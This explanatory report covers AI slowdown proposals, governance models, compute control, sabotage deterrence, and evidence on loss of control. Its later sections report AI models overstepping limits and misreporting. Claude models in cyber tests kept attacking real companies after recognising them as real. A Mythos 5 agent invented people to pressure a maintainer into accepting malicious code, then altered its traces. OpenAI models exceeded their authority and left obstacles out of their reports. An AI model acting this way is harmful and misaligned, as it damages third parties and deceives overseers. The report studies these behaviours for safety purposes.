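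In November, Amodei proposed more specific rules for American legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes one that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Regulators could extend the wait, and could block training if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days.

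As a rough calculation, suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, and each can do tasks twice as long as the previous one could. Task length would then grow 23-fold over 18 months. Adding a three-month wait to each cycle would reduce that to 6-fold, while a 14-day wait would only reduce it to about 16-fold. The real effect would probably be smaller in both cases, because people and older models would keep working on the next model during the wait.

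The rules would also need enforcement. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could specify risk reports well enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming them. He adds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Competition and lost benefits

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the main obstacle to slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Two AI companies might both prefer a slower race, but each would fear losing customers if it slowed down first.

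A company may also race for what it considers safety reasons. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley imagines a developer that thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if it leads, but only 60 percent if a rival does. By those estimates, stopping alone would make things worse. But every developer can make the same argument, and if three companies each believe they are the safest, none of them will stop.

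An agreement would remove that reason to race, but it might violate competition law, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that bound every company would avoid this problem, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that there was still no such law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. President Trump opposed a slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs his science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier. Whether that meets Sacks's objection depends on where regulators set the threshold, which Amodei leaves to them.

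Competition with China makes a long slowdown harder. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and that a slowdown must not let authoritarian states overtake them. A six-week pause fits easily within that lead, but an extra year or two may not. His plan therefore depends on China also slowing down, or on measures that hold it back, such as the chip restrictions he supports.

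Delay also deprives people of the benefits of AI. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay would lower the chance of a permanent catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent. Based on expected losses alone, the delay would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would do more than 100 times as much harm as losing a year of benefits. Human extinction would easily meet that test, but a cyberattack that cost $100 billion probably would not.

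Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, so this calculation can't settle the dispute. It does show why critics who expect only limited accidents oppose a delay that others think would sacrifice little. A delay would also sacrifice less than giving up AI for a year, since hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models. An internationally enforced halt could last longer than any of these proposals, but would need much stronger institutions.

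### Losing control slowly

Slow progress has its own danger. Oversight depends on someone noticing a problem, and small changes, like those in gradual disempowerment, may never seem like one.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to plan its staff's shifts. Twenty people used to do this work, but two of them leave every year and the hospital doesn't replace them. Nothing goes wrong, and the schedules improve. After ten years, nobody at the hospital can do the job, and training new planners would take six months. Managers can still switch off the AI at any time, but the hospital cannot run for six months without schedules.

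OpenAI has described a small change of this kind among its own researchers. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, apparently because coding agents had become good at solving these problems, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could work on other improvements. That was probably sensible, but if many teams do the same, OpenAI may find it harder to work without its agents when it next needs to pause them.

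The hospital could protect itself by keeping a few planners and having them write the schedules for one week each month. This would cost money every year and seem pointless as long as the AI worked well, so managers under pressure to save money would be tempted to stop. A pause in AI development would not help much, because the hospital would still depend on the model it already had.

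## Is AI easier to govern in few hands, in many, or under a halt?

AI developers find it hard to slow down together, so one remedy would be to have fewer of them. A government could merge its country's AI companies into a single project, which it could stop with one order. But that project would be harder to hold to account, because whoever ran it would have the country's most capable AI and no domestic rival to expose their mistakes.

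A worldwide halt would also have this problem, because somebody would have to enforce it. It would also require a way to find computers that could be used to violate it, and the agreement of at least the United States and China. Existing laws let governments see more of what developers do, but none lets anyone stop AI development worldwide.

### Five tests

Suppose a new AI model can help a novice design a dangerous virus, and a government wants everyone to stop using it. In a centralised world, one national laboratory has the only copy and can shut it down the same day. In a multipolar world, six companies in two countries have models that can do this. The government can order its own companies to stop, but it has to negotiate with the other country over the rest. In a decentralised world, the developer has published the model's weights (its trained parameters), and thousands of people have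 downloaded them. Even if the government bans the model, it cannot delete those copies.

Stopping a model is only part of governing it. The table compares the three worlds on five tests.

| Test | Centralised | Multipolar | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see what is built? | Only if the project lets them in | Partly, through products, rivals and regulators | Published models, yes; private modifications, no |
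| How many must obey an order to stop? | One project | A few developers and their governments | Everyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| Can people reverse a decision? | Yes for a model, perhaps not for the project's power | Usually, by withdrawing access | Not after the weights are public |
| Who can misuse the system? | The people who run it, and thieves | Several developers, their customers, and thieves | Anyone |
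| Who checks the controller? | Only the institutions above it | Rivals, courts, regulators and customers | Nobody controls the whole |

The centralised world does best on the second test and worst on the last. This may be why the experts surveyed in 2022 considered centralised diffusion the most harmful of the three. Its result on the third test is also mixed, because the laboratory can withdraw a bad model, but voters may be unable to undo the decision to centralise if the project's leaders can use its AI to stay in charge.

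### Four scenarios and their risks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, works to prevent AI from causing human extinction. Two members of its governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI:

- In **Off Switch and Halt**, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.
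- In a **US National Project**, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
- Under a **Light-Touch** approach, private companies lead and governments intervene little.
- Under a **Threat of Sabotage**, rival powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

They rate each scenario on four risks:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
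|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings depend heavily on MIRI's view that losing control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. A reader who expects alignment to be easier would lower the first-column ratings for the national project and the light-touch approach, which would remove much of the halt's advantage.

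The halt's ratings also seem to assume that it works. Barnett and Scher call it difficult to implement, but its scores do not reflect that difficulty. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent without a halt, 5 percent under a halt that holds, and 40 percent if the attempt fails and drives development into secret laboratories. Attempting a halt would then reduce the risk to 22.5 percent if it had an even chance of holding, but raise it to about 31 percent if it had only a one-in-four chance.

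### One Western project or several?

A US national project would have to do several difficult things: stay ahead of China, protect its models from theft, avoid provoking a war, and keep control of AI that was helping to build its successors. It would then have to turn its lead into stable power over other countries without becoming a tyranny. Barnett and Scher consider such a project reckless, but they include research questions about making it less dangerous because others advocate it.

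Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging the West's AI projects would be an improvement. It compares one project with several on racing, security and concentration of power.

Companies that belong to the same project no longer need to race each other to market. But regulation could also limit racing between separate companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, for example when developers look for faults in each other's models.

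The effect on China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can pause at a dangerous moment without being overtaken, so an American project that moved faster might later be able to move more carefully. But suppose the US is six months ahead and would gain another four months by pooling its companies' chips. If China then pools its own chips and also gains four months, the lead is still six months and both countries reach dangerous AI sooner. The US might also be less willing to pause, having created the project to win.

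**Security.** A single project has fewer systems to secure and can draw on government expertise, but it is also a more valuable target. If three companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of having a model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). A merged project would be safer if its chance of theft were 15 percent, but less safe if it attracted more determined spies who raised that chance to 30 percent.

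A single AI project could concentrate power more than competing companies would. A company with competitors has to sell its best AI or lose customers, but a single project could keep its best models for itself and leave everyone else with weaker ones. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover a secret loyalty, where someone has trained the AI to covertly serve a particular person or group. The project would also be close to the government, which would otherwise be one of the main checks on it.

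Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because of the danger to democracy. It suggests making a single project safer by, for example, limiting it to the first stage of training and to safety testing, and requiring it to share its models with private companies that would adapt and sell them. But a project with enough power might ignore these rules, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its services to survive.

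This conclusion depends on how the risks compare. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thought it was 50 percent might accept a greater danger of dictatorship to lower the risk of losing control. They would still have to show that a single project lowered that risk, and the effect on China makes that doubtful.

Advocates of a single project sometimes reply that it is inevitable, so people should focus on designing it well. The rising cost of training favours fewer developers, but not necessarily one. If training cost each company $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion, two companies could each take half and make a profit. Governments can also work with several contractors, as they do with weapons. Forethought suggests that the leading company could be required to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of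 the computing power used for its best one, to stop it getting too far ahead.

An international project would give more governments a role in checking whoever controls the AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how desirable such a project would be and what the best feasible version would look like. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would in effect become a world government. If that project were international, its members could check one another, but countries outside it would have little protection.

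### Dividing power among several developers

The opposite approach keeps AI in several hands and strengthens the institutions around it. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) make a legal argument for dividing power this way. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, though without giving them the rights of a person. They argue that systems which screen job applicants, approve loans and curate the news already exercise power, and that laws written for products or online platforms don't deal well with it.

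They distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Lawmakers can use these to trace how AI shifts power from one actor to another. For example, a welfare agency that relies on an AI system to interpret its rules still has formal authority over benefits, but it has lost some practical authority to the system and its supplier. An appeals process that only checks whether an official followed the rules may miss this shift.

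The proposed remedy borrows from federalism and the separation of powers, so that each actor can check the others. A single national project would fit this poorly, because the state would also be the developer and have privileged use of the AI. But the proposal assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little guidance on a secret project in an authoritarian state. Divided power also makes an emergency stop slower, since more people can object to it.

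Barnett and Scher doubt that several lightly regulated companies could remain safe for long. They think companies would race, foreign governments would steal models, and someone would eventually publish a dangerous one. One proposed solution is **defensive acceleration**, developing protective technology fast enough to stay ahead of attackers. This works only if defence keeps up in every field where an attack could be catastrophic. Better software can repair the flaws that hackers exploit, but an engineered virus may spread long before anyone can produce and distribute a vaccine, and the threat of retaliation would not stop a terrorist who was willing to die.

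This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but Forethought's preferred version of several projects would allow strong regulation, such as requiring a central body's approval before a developer trains a significantly more capable model. Rivals would still check each other, and the government could block training through a single body.

### Open models and training without a data centre

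Regulating a few companies controls a dangerous ability only until people outside those companies have it too. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best models with published weights were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. If that lag still applied, a government that discovered a dangerous ability in a private model would have about three months before one with published weights matched it. But the lag may vary widely between abilities, and a developer might decide not to publish the weights of a model with the dangerous ability.

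Publishing a model is hard to reverse, but it does not give everyone equal power. Running a large model for millions of users, or running thousands of agents at once, takes specialised chips that few people can afford, so governments can still intervene at the data centres that provide those chips.

New training methods could weaken that control. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates computers at several sites. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and no central organisation coordinates them.

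Both build on a method called data parallelism. Each group of chips has a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The groups then combine their updates, apply them to every copy and continue training. This used to require extremely fast connections, which is why developers put all the chips in one building. Newer methods often need 500 times less synchronisation, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. When volunteers trained a model called INTELLECT-1 this way, their computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

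A government can order the coordinator of a distributed training run to stop, but a fully decentralised network would have no coordinator. If one computer dropped out, the others would reorganise and carry on, and new ones could join without approval.

No such network was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote. The models trained across continents had only about 10 billion parameters and did worse on tests than other models of their size. Large companies can also adopt any improvement in these methods and apply it to many more chips. For now, decentralised training therefore does little to threaten control of the most capable models. It threatens a long halt more seriously, because the halt would have to stop people from slowly reaching the same abilities with whatever computers they had.

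Decentralisation has benefits too. Hospitals could jointly train a model without sending their patients' records to a technology company. A cooperative that owned its model would depend less on a few suppliers, which could protect people against the concentration of power that worries Forethought.

### Computer chips as a point of control

Governments can detect a building that uses as much electricity as a city more easily than they can detect an idea or a file. The largest AI training runs in 2025 used well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. **Compute governance** means controlling AI through the physical infrastructure it needs. Barnett and Scher argue that chips are a convenient target because advanced training needs many of them, large numbers are easy to detect, officials can count them, and only a few companies can make them.

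A system of control might begin with chip manufacturers recording the buyer and location of every advanced chip. Data centres above a certain size would have to report what they were running. If the reports looked wrong, inspectors could visit the site and check its logs. Governments could then cut off power, stop further chip sales or close the facility. None of these steps would require governments to understand how the AI worked.

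Several developments could weaken this control:

- **Better algorithms.** If the computing power needed for some ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years (10²⁶ ÷ 2⁵). It would then fall below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, though it would be just as dangerous.
- **Splitting the work.** A developer could divide a run of 10²⁶ calculations among 20 cloud providers. Each would see only 5 × 10²⁴. The whole run would still exceed the legal threshold, but no provider could tell unless they shared information.
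- **New factories.** A country that learned to make advanced chips itself would no longer depend on suppliers that its rivals could pressure.
- **Small amounts of further training.** If someone can turn an existing model into a dangerous one with relatively few chips, inspectors at the largest data centres may see nothing unusual.

Officials could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, but they would then have to monitor more and more ordinary computing. Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls and other limits on chips to matter for the foreseeable future, because the new training methods change how developers connect their chips and don't reduce the number they need. Chip controls are therefore most useful for slowing the largest developers over the next few years, and much less reliable as the only way to enforce a ban that has to last decades.

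### A halt with an off switch

Barnett and Scher ask governments to build an off switch for AI, so that a halt is possible later if people come to want one. They see too little political support to ask for an immediate halt. The switch would have several levels, from the lowest, which might stop a single system that had escaped its developer, to the highest, which would stop all dangerous development and use of AI for years.

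The proposed halt has three stages. Emergency measures would come first if an AI was already causing harm. A pause of months or years would follow, while countries negotiated and set up inspections. A longer moratorium would then last until researchers could show that further progress was safe, which might take decades. The US could begin alone if it had a long enough lead, and use that time to reach an agreement with China. If its lead was short, both countries would have to stop at once.

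The halt would fail if countries imposed it too late, after dangerous models had spread beyond inspectors' reach. Imposing it too early or too often would also do damage, because governments that had shut down useful systems over a false alarm might ignore the next warning. Someone also has to decide when the halt ends. If researchers never agreed that AI was safe, a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone choosing that.

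Past bans offer limited encouragement for a halt. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons. But Barnett and Scher acknowledge that AI will probably be far more useful, commercially and militarily, than most technologies the world has given up. Bans can also be hard to enforce. The Soviet Union signed the weapons convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to discover it.

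The fifth test also applies to a halt, because whoever controlled the switch could favour their own country's AI or suppress a rival's. Barnett and Scher propose a treaty that members would enforce collectively, with the same obligations for all. They still rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium, though they think it would be higher if one country imposed a halt after winning the race.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) criticise MIRI's outlook more broadly, analysing another MIRI text alongside an accelerationist manifesto and a statement by researchers concerned with present harms. They argue that all three make the future of AI seem predetermined, which narrows the choices policymakers consider, and that warnings of extinction in particular lead to calls for centralised control. This is a fair reason to ask who would control a halt, but it does not show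 that the warnings are wrong, because analysing how people describe a danger cannot establish how large the danger is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If rival countries won't sign a treaty, fear of sabotage might restrain them instead. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system called **Mutual Assured AI Malfunction**, or MAIM. A country that tried to dominate others with superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with a cyberattack that ruined a training run and escalate to missile strikes on a data centre.

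The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because they expect devastating retaliation. But MAIM relies on sabotaging a rival's AI project before it becomes dangerous, so it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

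For the threat to be credible, rivals have to act within the **breakout time**, which is how long a country needs to get from permitted AI to a decisive advantage:

time to detect + time to decide + time to sabotage < breakout time

If detection takes three months and the other steps take a month each, sabotage can work against a project that needs a year but comes too late against one that needs two months. David Abecassis, a critic of the plan, argues that AI systems that fully automate AI research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years, and that countries could agree to intervene at an earlier stage if progress proved faster.

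Detection may be the weakest part. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres reveal little about new algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, partly because the model had needed much less infrastructure than comparable American ones. The US could also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips and assuming it was close to superintelligence when it was only expanding its cloud services.

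Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 5 percent of suspicious projects are real attempts at dominance. Spies correctly identify 90 percent of those, but also raise the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is then:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

About two out of three attacks would hit a harmless project.

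Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They recommend inspections, regular talks and responses that start mild and escalate in steps. They are right about the underlying problem, but a doctrine that treats attacks on data centres as legitimate self-defence could make governments more willing to act on a mistaken report. Its supporters need to show that the added communication outweighs this effect.

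Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a different objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it. The threat of sabotage therefore gives it little reason not to try, since it might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that the threat would still slow the country down, because it would have to spend money protecting its data centres. They add that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. This makes MAIM more plausible as a way to delay a determined rival than to deter one.

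MAIM also requires security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival states to spy on a project and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles. Rivals would then have to accept the project or risk war.

Two rivals could also deter each other from seeking military dominance and still build misaligned AI for profit. Barnett and Scher therefore regard sabotage as an incomplete solution. They add that countries could make it more stable by allowing inspections and dismantling some data centres, as they once scrapped warships and nuclear missiles under arms treaties. The result would resemble an off switch. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope that deterrence will lead to verified agreements. They disagree with MIRI mainly over whether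 countries would accept inspections before threatening each other.

### Binding laws and voluntary promises

Existing rules most closely resemble those of a regulated multipolar world. Some are binding, and others rely on voluntary compliance.

| Arrangement | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding; enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and fine developers |
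| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding since January 1, 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Safety and reporting duties for large developers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on September 29, 2026; voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
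| US–China dialogue | Announced on September 25, 2026; no binding limits on AI | A channel for AI incidents, and further talks |

The European rules have the strongest penalties. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Californian law may still work through publicity, since courts, journalists and investors can compare a company's conduct with its own published safety framework and cite specific breaches.

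The Commission's power comes mainly from controlling access to the European market. It can make a company withdraw a model from sale in Europe, but it probably has little power over a model that an American laboratory uses only internally.

The White House accord covers six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. An outside auditor could tell the public much more about what they are building. But the accord is only a promise, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, and companies that never signed are not covered.

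The dialogue with China is the only one of these arrangements that includes both leading AI powers. Its incident channel could be useful even if they distrust each other, because one government could explain a suspicious event before the other responded. The two sides planned another exchange by November 2026. Neither has given the other the right to inspect its data centres, so a halt would still need a separate agreement with inspectors and penalties.

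## How well are present systems kept under control?

An incident channel helps only if somebody notices the incident. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. It stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs, but the earliest break-in, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Evidence about how well people control present systems comes from cases like these and from experiments. Researchers can repeat and vary an experiment, but a model may act differently in real work than in a made-up scenario.

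### Nineteen studies of eight properties

Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the experimental evidence for active loss of control. They listed eight properties that published accounts treat as necessary for it, then chose 19 studies that had tested AI models for at least one of these properties.

| Property | Studies for / against | Judgement | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
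| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Mostly coding and other harmless technical work |
| Autonomous replication (making copies of itself and keeping them running) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | The two studies disagree |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but fails elsewhere) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | The behaviour may only be inconsistent |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Cooperative participants in controlled conditions |
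| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Artificial training or prompts |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Crisis scenarios that push models towards resistance |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Models may remember test questions from training |
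| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to get a result) | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Most studies prompted the models heavily |

The reviewers graded each study on three kinds of validity, because a study can report a striking result and still be poor evidence. Suppose researchers testing for self-preservation tell a model that its operators are about to shut it down and that the only way to prevent this is to harm someone.

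- **Construct validity** is whether the experiment measures the property it claims to. The model may be solving the puzzle in front of it and have no interest in surviving.
- **Content validity** is whether it covers the whole property. This experiment would miss a model that hides its abilities or gathers resources long before anyone threatens to shut it down.
- **External validity** is whether the result would hold in ordinary use, where an AI rarely faces such a stark choice.

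Three of the paper's authors independently graded each kind of validity as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided the final grade. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments and 75 grades.

### From grades to judgements

A fixed rule turns the three grades for a study into one judgement:

- A single "insufficient" makes the study speculative.
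- At least two grades of "reasonable", with no "insufficient", make the property highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study found evidence against it.
- Any other combination makes it weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

For example, one study reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. It received "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two criteria, so it counts as weakly plausible evidence of self-replication. The other replication study also received one "reasonable" and two "cautions", but found that models fell short on tasks they would need for replication. Because the two studies have similar ratings but conflicting findings, self-replication is classed as speculative overall.

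None of the 25 assessments was rated "reasonable" for external validity, so a study could reach the highest grade only if it was rated reasonable for both other kinds of validity. Just one study did, and it found evidence *against* situational awareness.

The raters did not agree much more than chance would predict. Any two of them gave the same grade about 73 percent of the time. But nearly four out of five grades were "caution", so raters who scattered their grades at random in those proportions would have agreed about 64 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the remaining gap that they closed:

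(0.729 − 0.642) ÷ (1 − 0.642) ≈ 0.24

Another measure of agreement, which is more reliable when one grade dominates, gives 0.67. The raters rarely disagreed by two grades, and they split three ways on only one of the 75 grades. But they could see AI-written criticisms of each study, so their grades were not fully independent.

Small changes in how strict the rater is affect the ratings more. Uuk and colleagues estimate that a stricter rater would call only strategic deception weakly plausible and six other properties speculative. They estimate that a more generous rater would raise deception and agency to highly plausible.

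### Weak evidence and low risk

"Weakly plausible" describes how strong the evidence is, not how likely loss of control is. Better experiments could show that loss of control is a serious danger or a remote one. The review doesn't multiply or average the eight judgements, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine.

The reviewers' choice of studies probably favours the view that the danger is real. They gave priority to influential work, and an experiment in which a model deceives people attracts more attention than one in which nothing happens. Even so, none of their judgements went above "weakly plausible".

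The cut-off date has the opposite effect. The reviewers searched for studies until August 2025, so they assessed models released up to the middle of that year. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were involved in the incidents of 2026, are more capable than any model in the review.

The rule for combining studies also accounts poorly for changes in models over time. A property can be rated "highly plausible" only if no study provides even weak evidence against it. One study found that 2025 models mostly failed at stealthy deception, so the rule, read literally, would keep deception at "weakly plausible" however strong the evidence from later models became. Anyone using the method for continuous monitoring would have to drop old negative results as well as add new results.

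### Why situational awareness came out differently

In experiments on situational awareness, a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily understand what a test is. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported that models often detect when someone is evaluating them, but the models may have seen the public tests during training. The reviewers graded the study's construct validity "insufficient".

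Phuong and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this explanation, and the models they tested failed. Their study is the only one with two grades of "reasonable". Without it, the evidence would be two weak studies in favour and two weak studies against, and the overall judgement would be that the property is speculative.

This judgement has probably aged worst. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's safety document for its November 2026 model reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, which thezvi says was already highly aware. Developers' reports of such signs are not controlled experiments, and memorised tests could still explain some of the signs. But the reports concern models more than a year newer than those in the review.

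### Three breaches at Anthropic

Researchers can't responsibly release an AI on the internet to see whether it attacks anyone, so tests for the most dangerous properties may always be a poor guide to real-world behaviour. In 2026, several organisations accidentally ran something close to that experiment.

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that in six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the tests, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and there was no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its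 testing partner, Irregular. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring it uses in its products.

Three different models reached real targets, and each reacted differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company whose website had the same name. Over four runs it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and carried on.
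- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
- **An internal test model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the company was real, it stopped without anyone telling it to.

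The registry's own security removed the package after about an hour. Only Anthropic's review uncovered the rest, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

All three breaches are deviations, the mildest of the three degrees of lost control, because they did limited damage and were easy to stop. But Stix and colleagues measure persistence by how hard a harm is to interrupt, which leaves out how long people take to discover it.

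### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested seven models as agents on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It isolated them from its other systems but switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and July 28.

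In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent harmful files and messages to real people, and left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

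On July 28, general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, so this too was a deviation. It could have been much worse, because malicious code in a widely used project can spread to everyone who installs it, and one person's judgement prevented that.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of its total of 43, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the tenth, out of 35, and the other five models had none in 44. These figures aren't reliable rates for each model, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused what it had left. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 aren't a reliable rate either, because many of those runs may never have had a working connection. The difference between one in five and one in 23,500 mostly shows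 how much the setting matters.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation announced further cases on the same day as AISI, and that some of the disclosed hacking attempts had succeeded.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 for complicated tasks with little supervision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to exceed its authority without checking first and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either problem. The model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press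 Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company saw a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. That is plausible, since an agent that keeps looking for ways to finish a task will more often find one its user would have forbidden.

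The conduct was at most a deviation, and OpenAI stopped it by shelving the model. Testing before release should work this way, although the developer's tests don't always give the same results as other people's. When OpenAI launched the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it used a test based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards of the public product, and Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks.

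OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. According to its safety document, as quoted by thezvi, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. So at least part of the problem with honest reporting seems to have remained.

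Rai also mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. This is too little information to judge the incident's severity, which depends on what records the model reached, what it did with them and how OpenAI found out.

### Faults in the set-up and faults in conduct

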